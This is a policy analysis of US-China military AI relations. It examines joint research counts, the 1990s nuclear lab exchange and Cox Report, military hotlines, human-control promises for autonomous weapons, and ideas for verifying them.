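*Containment Breach*, a later report by the House Select Committee on China, applied the same approach to research funded by the Energy Department. Other organisations have differed on which Chinese institutions to count as military. *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), by Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence on such risks, counts American organisations that worked with the PLA's own research institutes. Fox News reported on a study by Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation that looked at two state-backed AI laboratories with ties to CETC, a Chinese defence electronics company.

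| Count | Period | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Pentagon funding | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 1,400 papers with Chinese partners, over 700 of them with defence-linked partners |
| House Select Committee on China, Energy Department funding | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 4,350 papers with Chinese partners, about 2,200 of them with defence-linked partners |
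| Strider Technologies, PLA research institutes | Since 2017 | More than 500 American organisations |
| Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation, two AI laboratories | Since 2020 | About 3,000 papers with Western co-authors |

Only the last row is specifically about AI laboratories, and it includes Europeans. For scale, The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) cites Georgetown University data showing that American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade. Dividing the last row's count by that total wouldn't give the share with military links, because the two counts cover different people and years.

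CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has counted AI papers by PLA-run universities and the Seven Sons, but its counts don't separate out those written with Americans. The number of such joint papers is the figure that matters most to the argument. By 2018 the Seven Sons were publishing more of their AI research in English-language venues than in Chinese ones, so American researchers can read much of it too.

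A narrower definition of a military partner would help only a little. CRSI, a research security group whose founder supplied data and software for the House study, examined papers from 2019 to mid-2025 and included only national laboratories that China designates for defence (CRSI 2026). CRSI concedes that separating these from other Chinese laboratories that do defence research may be "a semantic exercise".

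### What a shared byline leaves out

A co-authored paper doesn't show who learned from whom. According to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), Chinese researchers were the first authors of more than 75 per cent of recent joint AI papers with Americans. First authors usually do most of the work, so the Americans may often have learned as much as they taught. In the same study, more than 70 per cent of AI papers with a Chinese author had no foreign co-author, so Chinese AI is unlikely to depend heavily on joint projects.

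Joint research can also give the American side resources. The House investigators found an Army-funded paper on hydrogen production, by researchers at MIT and Peking University, whose acknowledgements listed computing time on supercomputers built by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The committee worried that this exposed American research to the Chinese military, but the Americans also had some of their calculations done on Chinese machines.

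The counts are even harder to interpret because the research is published. If an American publishes a method for coordinating drones, a PLA engineer can read it whether or not the American had a Chinese co-author. Collaborators also learn what the paper leaves out, such as which approaches failed, how to tune the code and what the team plans to try next.

The committee gives an example from Duke University, where a Chinese doctoral student worked in an Air Force-funded laboratory that built a device to hide objects from microwaves. The student allegedly passed unpublished research to China, and Duke lost the chance to publish some of its findings first. A count of joint papers would not measure that loss, and it would include hundreds of papers whose Chinese authors took home only what they published.

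Some Pentagon officials argued that fundamental research should stay open if it is neither classified nor controlled. The committee replied that China exploits this openness. A ban on Chinese co-authors would solve only part of that problem, because the PLA could still read what Americans publish without them.

### The exchange between nuclear weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for joint research on military AI is US-China nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, which involved a much more dangerous technology. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's account by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped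 to start the programme.

Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with basic science, then move on to warhead safety. Officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. In July 1994 the State Department approved cooperation limited at first to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's part of the work, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). At a 1997 workshop, Americans explained how weapons scientists help a government decide which exports to control. Another group compared computer models of how material spreads through the atmosphere, which can help detect a nuclear test.

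The largest project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room at a civilian institute, the material, and instruments for measuring it without damaging it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. Each side could see the whole system work without learning anything about the other's warheads.

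China also had secrets to protect. The Americans proposed a joint study of ground tremors from mining blasts, so that monitors would not mistake them for nuclear tests. A Chinese test institute declined because the data might have helped the Americans work out the size of past Chinese explosions.

### How the Americans screened it

Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who worked on Chinese affairs, describes the American precautions in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Officials from several agencies first approved a short list of subjects. A committee with one member from each laboratory then planned the work and dealt with the Chinese on behalf of all the laboratories. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, warned American scientists how someone might draw secrets out of them, and questioned the scientists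 after trips. The American embassy in Beijing had to approve each visit to China.

Chinese visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. Americans in China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Neither government paid the other. The supervision was heavy for such a small programme, which at its peak used the time of about two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

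### The Cox Report and its critics

The programme ended because of a scandal mostly about other matters. In 1998 a House committee under the Republican Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October it widened the inquiry to include espionage at the weapons laboratories. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats all approved the final report, according to the USC US-China Institute's *Cox Report, 1999* (1999).

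The report alleged that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview*. Much of the suspicion began with a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in 1995 with detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The report said that visits and conferences under the laboratory exchange helped China identify and target American weapons scientists. It also criticized the US government for never definitively assessing the exchange's risks and benefits.

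Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, answered in the volume by Johnston and colleagues that the committee had not linked any specific loss to open scientific exchanges. He pointed out in a separate article, *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, that the committee had not weighed costs against benefits either. China denied having stolen any nuclear secrets.

An intelligence review led by Admiral David Jeremiah was more cautious. According to Hecker, it found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its work. The reviewers thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. They could not tell how much spying, scientific contacts, publications and China's own research had each contributed.

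The Jeremiah review is the best evidence because its members saw classified material and had not run the laboratory exchange programme. It supports the charge of espionage but does not establish whether the programme was to blame. Hecker and Di Capua make a good case that the controls were strict, though both had a stake in the programme's reputation.

### How it ended, and what each side had learned

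In February 1999, Chinese institutions began to postpone or cancel meetings, and American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact. The US government prosecuted Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

An attempt to restart the programme a few years later failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research wanted it to say that the past cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal but not that it had benefited both sides.

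Work with Chinese civilian institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped to improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

China's weapons scientists still had Russian partners after the exchange ended. Hecker found that CAEP had worked with Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s, on subjects closer to weapons than the Americans had allowed. In 1993, for example, a Russian team visited CAEP to calibrate sensors used in high-pressure experiments. The cooperation was still going on in 2020.

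The Americans lost a source of information of their own. On earlier visits to China's test site, they had learned about the geology and depth of its tunnels, which later helped them estimate the power of Chinese explosions more precisely, according to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. But the visits did not show them everything. While Hecker's delegation was visiting CAEP in October 1994, the academy tested a nuclear device elsewhere in China without Hecker's knowledge.

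Hecker argues that China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted particular secrets. Knowing how to recruit scientists, check computer codes against experiments and run a good laboratory remains useful after a design goes out of date. The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) later rebuilt itself along American lines, with its own graduate school and large research machines.

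Hecker uses this to answer the charge that China succeeded simply by stealing, but it also gives opponents of joint research a better argument than the Cox Report did. If the lasting benefit was an understanding of how Americans do science, screening documents and locking doors would not have kept China from gaining it. Still, the small programme of the 1990s can't have been the main source of that understanding, because Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, thousands of Chinese students had attended American universities, and the Americans described much of their approach in public.

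### Why Russia was an easier partner

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American weapons laboratories ran a much larger programme with their Russian counterparts. The Soviet authorities had protected nuclear material mainly with elite troops and had kept poor accounts of it. When the economy collapsed, some guards went unpaid. American scientists helped install instruments and improve the accounts. Panofsky reported that by 1999 about half of the institutions in the former Soviet Union that stored weapons-usable material had received upgrades, and nobody had documented a loss large enough to make a bomb. This record is encouraging but doesn't prove that the programme prevented a theft.

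Washington had less reason to worry about helping a rival when its nuclear scientists worked with Russia than when they worked with China. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so Russian and American scientists were near equals. China had carried out about 45 and had more to learn. The danger in Russia was also more urgent, since a terrorist with stolen Russian plutonium would have threatened both Russia and the United States. The United States therefore funded work in Russia but sent no money to China.

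The Russian programme also included basic science, and Hecker thought this built the trust needed for more sensitive subjects. The same approach would have carried more risk with China. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. These were the safest subjects for the Americans to share, but CAEP was more interested in basic science, partly because cooperation would let it improve its research more cheaply.

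Refusing to share safety technology can also be a mistake. In the early 1980s, Chinese weapons specialists asked for help with permissive action links, the nuclear locks that Washington had described to Moscow in the 1960s. Washington refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1994, Hecker and colleagues suspected that China might have got help from Russia instead. In the meantime, the refusal may have left Chinese warheads less secure than they could have been, without making the United States safer.

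### Can AI projects copy these safeguards?

Much of what made the nuclear exchange fairly safe has an equivalent in AI. The right-hand column describes an imagined project to test whether chatbots invent facts about ships' cargoes.

| Safeguard | Nuclear exchange | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow subject | Guarding and measuring nuclear material | Finding false statements, with no work on recognising or tracking ships |
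| Open methods | Unclassified techniques, some of which international inspectors used | Published test designs |
| A neutral test object | A vault at a civilian institute | A model anyone can download, and invented cargo documents |
| No access to real systems | Classified areas closed to visitors | No military models, data or networks |

The Pentagon-funded papers on swarms and moving targets would fail the first criterion. So a project can avoid the most worrying subjects in the House study and still be useful.

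Physical barriers work less well for AI. An escort can keep a visitor out of a weapons workshop, but a researcher with permission to use some code can copy all of it in seconds, perhaps without the owner knowing. Panofsky noted that even in the nuclear case, no barrier could stop a determined insider from carrying information out on a disk or in memory.

A stolen copy is also more useful in AI than in nuclear weapons. China could not turn information about the W-88 into a weapon without making the parts and, for a truly new design, testing it. Harold Agnew, another former director of Los Alamos, argued that no responsible designer would stockpile a warhead based on foreign computer codes. A copied ship classifier, by contrast, runs on any suitable computer. The PLA would still have to connect it to its own sensors, retrain it on military images and test it before a commander could rely on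 it, but that is much less work than building a warhead.

The two countries would therefore be safer sharing only AI work that each would be happy for the other to copy. The nuclear demonstration met this standard, because the Americans wanted China to adopt their methods of guarding plutonium. A test of whether chatbots invent ships' cargoes would meet it too. If the PLA used the test on its own chatbots, it would be less likely to board an American ship by mistake. A better ship classifier would not meet the standard, even if the partners developed it to protect fishing boats.

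Even under this standard, Chinese researchers would learn how Americans organise their testing. This is the kind of lasting knowledge Hecker describes, and some of it would help them develop weapons. That risk seems acceptable for a small project on a narrow subject with a civilian partner, but it is much harder to justify for years of open-ended work with a PLA laboratory.

### The finding that would settle it

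For a better study, researchers could take a few hundred AI papers that Americans wrote with PLA-linked partners and match each with an American-only paper of about the same date and subject. They would then search Chinese patents, military contracts and technical writing for the methods from both groups. If Chinese weapons developers used the joint methods more often or much sooner, that would be evidence that collaboration itself gives an advantage. If they used both equally, opponents of joint research would have to argue against open publication instead.

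Some of the material needed to trace joint research to military use exists. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related contract from the Chinese military. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to defence. Datenna's *Research Security with Chinese Entities Continues to Trouble U.S. Institutions* (2026) examines what PLA-linked universities did with Pentagon-funded research afterwards. Such tracing is much more informative with a comparison group, because a PLA-linked university would probably have worked on military subjects even without an American partner.

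Even a well-matched study could mislead. PLA-linked researchers may choose joint projects on subjects the PLA already wants studied, which would make collaboration look more valuable than it is. Secrecy would make it look less valuable, since the most sensitive uses never appear in public contracts. American intelligence agencies could fill some of the gaps, though the Jeremiah reviewers couldn't separate the effects of spying from those of scientific contact even with secret sources.

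One well-documented case could do more to change minds than another count of papers. Opponents would need to show that an unpublished method from a joint AI project later appeared in a Chinese weapon. Supporters would need to show that a joint team found a dangerous fault after each country's own testers had missed it. Without such a case, supporters will struggle to explain why the two countries shouldn't take the less risky option of testing separately and comparing results.

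## Do talks and promises change what militaries do?

Talks and promises carry less risk than joint research, but critics doubt that they achieve much. The American and Chinese armed forces have had a formal way to discuss accidents at sea since 1998, and their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but both channels have failed when the two sides most needed them.

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September won't slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power. They also have no enforcement or verification. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, which may make accidental escalation less likely, rather than as arms control. She expects Cold War experience to be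 only a partial guide because today's rivalry and technology are different.

By this standard, a channel can succeed even if both countries build every weapon they had planned. It fails if nobody answers, or if the two militaries operate their ships and aircraft as dangerously as before.

### The maritime agreement of 1998

The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on January 19, 1998. It established "a consultation mechanism to strengthen military maritime safety" (*Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, 1998). Officers meet every year, with working groups in between and special meetings if both sides agree. They can discuss how ships should communicate, how to avoid accidents, and search and rescue. The agreement sets no rules for how captains or pilots should behave, and it didn't create a hotline.

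The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 was much stricter. The Federation of American Scientists records that the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The resulting rules barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks. The rules were easy to check because a captain could see whether the other ship was obeying them.

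Washington and Beijing started with less partly because they disagreed about the law. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* describes the 1998 agreement as an American attempt to resolve disputes over the law of the sea. The United States holds that its forces may gather intelligence up to the edge of China's territorial waters, 12 nautical miles from the coast. China objects to these missions throughout its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles. China therefore wanted to discuss why American forces were operating near its coast, rather than how they could do so safely, as the Americans wanted.

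In 2014 the two ministries added non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they extended them to aircraft. The rules gave the meetings something more specific to discuss. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025), officers in Hawaii reviewed typical encounters and how well each side had followed the rules in November 2025. CGTN (2026) reported that they met there again in May 2026.

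Drone ships would fit easily on that agenda. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a crew, so officers would first need to agree that the rules apply to ships without crews.

### When nobody answered

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter of regret.

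The maritime agreement was three years old and covered aircraft, but it did not require either side to pick up the telephone. It was more useful afterwards. The two sides held a special meeting under it in Guam that September and their third annual meeting in April 2002, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002), then part of the State Department.

The collision also strengthened the American case for a hotline. A US defence official told AFP (2005) that China had earlier set aside the idea of a permanently staffed line between the defence ministers but now seemed to be considering it closely. The ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In practice, aides usually arrange calls beforehand, which limits the link's use in an emergency. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that American calls had rung for hours in an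 empty room.

In August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of talks with the United States in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan: the maritime meetings, the annual defence policy talks and the talks between regional commanders. Its forces were holding large exercises around the island at the time, which made an accident more likely than usual.

CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) cited the US shootdown of a Chinese balloon in February 2023 as a reason to develop confidence-building measures for military AI. But the two defence ministries already had a telephone link at the time, and China refused to use it.

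Washington has cut military contacts too. It suspended them in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown, and President Clinton restored them in 1993 (Kan, 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*).

### The resumption and the unsigned memorandum

Military talks restarted after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. The maritime working group met in Honolulu the following April for the first time since December 2021, according to VOV World, Vietnam's international broadcaster. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to his Chinese counterpart later that month, as Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*.

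The recovery in military talks was incomplete. In November 2024, days after the two presidents promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, China's defence minister declined to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin. This was the first breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese website on the South China Sea, attributes the refusal to American arms sales to Taiwan. It notes that the maritime talks still went ahead as planned, and credits their flexible, non-binding format and the lower rank of the people who attend.

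At the September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported. Their working group met for the fourth time in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the officers discussed additional channels.

The memorandum that the armed forces promised to sign "as soon as possible" has made less visible progress. Xinhua didn't mention it in its English account of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19. A few days earlier, according to a summary in the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post had reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations. If that report, which relied on unnamed sources, is right, Washington is also an obstacle.

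### Why China took some calls and refused others

At least two urgent American calls did get through. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, later told the Senate that he had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 because intelligence suggested China feared an American attack. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley assured the Chinese general that no attack was coming.

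| Date | Event | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Aircraft collision | Left American diplomats waiting for hours, then negotiated |
| October 2020 and January 2021 | Fears of an American attack | Took both calls |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Cancelled three sets of military talks |
| February 2023 | Americans shoot down the balloon | Refused the call |
| November 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | Refused a ministers' meeting but kept the maritime talks |
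| November 2025 to November 2026 | Leaders seek steadier relations | Attended the regular meetings |

Beijing seems to have answered calls when it wanted information from the caller, and refused them when talking might have looked like accepting something it was protesting against. Lower-ranking officers could keep meeting because a working group attracts less attention than a meeting between ministers. Chinese officers may also have been unable to respond until their leaders had agreed on a position, which would explain the delay in 2001 but not the outright refusal in 2023.

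An AI incident could fall into either group. If an American drone ship lost contact with its operator and headed towards a Chinese destroyer, Beijing would want to know whether anyone had ordered it to. If the drone had already killed Chinese sailors, the call would be more like the one in 2023. Beijing would therefore be more likely to answer a call made before anyone was hurt.

It's harder to tell whether the talks made encounters safer. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American commanders reported a marked improvement after the Woodside summit, when military talks resumed.

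The surge began in 2021, while the channels were still open, so this is weaker evidence for talks than it looks. The improvement probably came from orders in Beijing, and the leaders who wanted safer flying also wanted to resume talks. The meetings may still have helped by letting officers discuss particular intercepts and ask for changes. A better test would be a period when relations worsened but the maritime meetings continued. If pilots kept their distance then, that would be stronger evidence that the meetings helped.

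### Do the human-control promises forbid anything?

For the two promises, the question is whether either country has had to change a plan. Nothing public shows that it has.

American policy on autonomous weapons already fits the promise that Bessent described after Shenzhen. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, but senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. In a 2018 paper for UN weapons talks, the US government explained that human judgment requires broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

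Bessent said humans should be "involved", so an American drone that meets the directive would probably also meet the promise. The directive also leaves Washington free to expand its programmes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States may develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that the order allows for a classified annex, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge how the rules on human oversight had changed. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text was public by early December. If the important parts are secret, Chinese officials won't be able to compare them with what Trump agreed to.

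The Pentagon has also continued its plans for autonomous forces. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Exactly two months later, and less than two weeks after the Shenzhen meeting, an internal memo set deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command for autonomous weapons doesn't break a promise to involve humans, but the timing suggests that the promise didn't lead the Pentagon to pause its plans.

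American nuclear policy already went further than the 2024 promise. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear strategy kept a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought a ban on AI launch decisions in 2023, so the presidents' promise can't have been the original reason for one.

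China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, which makes the comparison much harder. Its public documents say humans must take final responsibility, but they don't explain who approves a drone strike or what that person must check. The Pentagon also believes China is preparing its nuclear forces to launch on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. AI could help analyse the warning data in the few minutes available, and the 2024 promise allows this.

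So far, each government seems to have promised not to do things it had no plans to do. If defensive systems later become so fast that officers want to remove people from the process, the promises may still prevent it.

### What compliance would look like

To check whether humans control a weapon, an inspector would want to know what evidence the officer saw before approving a target, how long the officer had to decide, how often officers reject targets, and whether the weapon could have fired without approval. Proof that an officer approved the strike would not be enough, because an officer can approve every target after seeing only the software's label.

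The Senate committee's draft would require some of the necessary records. Weapons would have to store the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the office responsible for testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The records would be for American officials, and the draft gives Chinese inspectors no access.

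### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Countries can count each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite and estimate a missile's range from its test flights. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. But a drone that needs human approval before firing looks the same as one that doesn't. Engineers could remove the approval requirement with a software update after the inspectors left and restore it before the next visit.

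Showing inspectors the code wouldn't fully solve this. The owner would risk revealing how to fool the weapon, and the part that recognises targets is usually a trained network, whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict by reading it. Inspectors might also examine the wrong machine, because the software that combines sensor data and selects targets may run on a server far from the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this software is a weapon system in its own right. Inspectors would need an agreed list of what to inspect, but *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

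Command procedures are even harder to observe. A manual may require officers to examine the original evidence, but outsiders can't see whether they do so when they are tired.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who favour banning autonomous weapons, proposed a partial solution in 2013. A weapon would record what its sensors detected and what its operator ordered. A computer would reduce each record to a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. The country would keep the record secret but deposit the hash with an outside body. If another country later accused it of an autonomous attack, it could show investigators the record, and they could check it against the hash.

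| Check | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records of attacks | That nobody changed a record after depositing its hash | Records faked from the start, and attacks nobody recorded |
| Observers at exercises | What drones do when they lose contact with their operators | Different software used in wartime |
| Shared tests, with results kept private | That both sides know how to look for a danger | Whether either side acted on its results |

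Observers at exercises would be the most familiar of these, because the two armed forces agreed in 2014 to encourage visits to each other's exercises. The article *MAD problem* describes the option of agreeing on tests without exchanging results. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University explains there that governments might prefer this because data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from information that helps develop AI. But a country that keeps its results private gives its rival little reason to believe it has passed the tests.

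### How two rivals measured nuclear tests together

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They signed it in 1974 but didn't bring it into force until 1990. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and scientists disagreed about how to tell.

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the waves it sends through the earth, but those waves pass more easily through the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock under Nevada. A 150-kiloton explosion therefore measured about magnitude 6.1 in Kazakhstan and about 5.7 in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada scale to the Kazakh explosion would have estimated it at more than 400 kilotons and accused Moscow of cheating.

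The Reagan administration wanted to measure nuclear explosions on site, while Moscow preferred seismic monitoring. In 1988 they tried both in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American explosion on August 17, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14.

For the American method, scientists lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists used electrical pulses to measure how quickly the cable was getting shorter. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster, so they could calculate the explosion's size without using distant seismic stations, then check the seismic estimates against the result.

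The method also raised a worry that instruments so close to a bomb might pick up secret information about its design. The negotiators later provided for equipment to block signals unrelated to the size of the explosion. They wrote both on-site and seismic measurement into a new protocol to the treaty in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

The experiment gave Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a tested way to check the limit and showed each side that it could accept the other's inspectors. It didn't create the political will for a treaty, because both leaders already wanted better relations. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the new rules came too late to apply to Soviet explosions.

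American and Chinese researchers could try something similar with a drone invented for the test. The hosts would prepare two versions of its software, one that needs a person's approval to fire and one that doesn't. In each trial, the hosts would pick a version at random, and the visitors would examine the sealed records, watch the drone in a simulator and say which version they had been given. Visitors who were only guessing would be right in at least 15 of 20 trials about 2 per cent of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a score. The researchers would learn how to check a promise without improving either country's weapons.

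The hosts should also be allowed to swap the software after the inspection. Unlike an explosion, a drone's software can change after it has been examined, so a method that can't detect a swap wouldn't be much use in a treaty.

### What an unverified promise is worth

Promises without inspections have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union, expecting a military advantage, secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme after joining it. A president has much less to gain from letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war, so the 2024 promise can be useful even though nobody can verify it. The temptation to cheat is stronger with conventional weapons, because a drone that doesn't wait for approval may react faster and keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio.

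An unverified promise can also help people inside each government. A PLA engineer who thinks a new command system gives the software too much authority can quote Xi to a superior. An American officer can quote Trump in the same way if the White House puts his words in writing.

But believing the promise too readily could make an accident worse. Suppose a faulty Chinese drone attacks an American ship without anyone's approval. An American commander who trusts that Chinese weapons always have a human in control would conclude that someone in the PLA ordered the attack. The Chinese officer who calls to explain would have to admit a broken promise as well as a malfunction. Both militaries therefore need the incident channel even if they intend to keep the promise.

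The revised American directive could provide some early evidence of the promise's effect if it required a person to approve operations that the 2023 version would have let a weapon begin by itself, and if officials linked the change to Shenzhen. A published PLA regulation specifying who must confirm a target, and from what evidence, would be the Chinese equivalent. Encounters at sea could provide more evidence, for example if Chinese drones reliably stopped or turned back when they lost contact with their operators.

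It would be more convincing still if either military's records showed that it had rejected a faster weapon because the weapon left no time for a person to decide and so would have broken the promise.

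## Why the mix of talk and research varies

In 2025 the American and Chinese governments held no AI talks, but scholars from the two countries kept meeting and scientists kept publishing together. In 2026 the governments restarted their talks, while Washington made joint research harder. Six factors might explain why the mix of talk and research changes: how much usable knowledge a form of cooperation transfers, whether it needs a leader's backing, what the law allows, who pays, which ministry is responsible for the subject, and how each side judges its lead in AI.

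None of the six factors explains the whole record. The presidents' backing best explains when official AI talks take place, and the choice of ministry helps explain what officials talk about. Fear of giving away knowledge, and the American laws based on that fear, help explain why the two governments do no joint research on AI, but not why their countries' scientists do so much of it.

### What changed from period to period

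| Period | Official AI talks | Unofficial talks | Joint research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-2022 | None between the two countries alone | The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue begins | China is the main foreign partner on American AI safety papers |
| 2023-2024 | Geneva meeting; nuclear promise | First glossary; scientists' dialogues begin | Civilian papers continue; the renewed science agreement leaves out AI |
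| January 2025 to April 2026 | None | Both dialogues continue | Civilian papers continue; Congress extends the Pentagon's funding ban |
| May to November 2026 | New dialogue and incident channel; reported promise on military decisions | Both sides' scholars propose agendas for the official talks | 30 American universities cut ties with listed institutions |

Official AI talks happen only when both presidents want AI on the agenda. The talks began after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, stopped when Biden left office, and resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. A meeting alone isn't enough, since no AI talks followed when Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025.

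Explaining talks by whether a president wanted them could be circular, since the easiest way to tell whether he wanted them is to see whether they happened. But there is separate evidence for 2025. Trump revoked Biden's main AI safety order within hours of taking office, Yaqi Li recounts in the China Focus essay on AI governance research. That September, the director of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

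The armed forces' maritime meetings continued under both presidents, perhaps because the armed forces run them. The Geneva talks had no permanent institution to run them. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes Seth Center, one of the two leaders of the American delegation, as an acting special envoy. Neither the talks nor Center's position survived the change of administration, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis by the New York non-profit Asia Society.

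The Asia Society blames this on Washington and Beijing using generalists instead of institutions that could test advanced models, but MacCarthy and Schonander describe the two American leaders as technical experts. Either way, no agency had the job of continuing the work after they left. Assigning the work to a permanent agency would protect it only partly. The maritime meetings continued under a new president in 2025, but the dispute over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan had interrupted them in 2022.

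No statute stopped the State Department or the Treasury from discussing AI with China in 2025, so the law can't explain the gap in official talks. The law explains more about research, where the rules have tightened even when relations improved. In December 2024, a month after the nuclear promise, the two governments left AI out of their new science agreement. Reuters reported that on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres.

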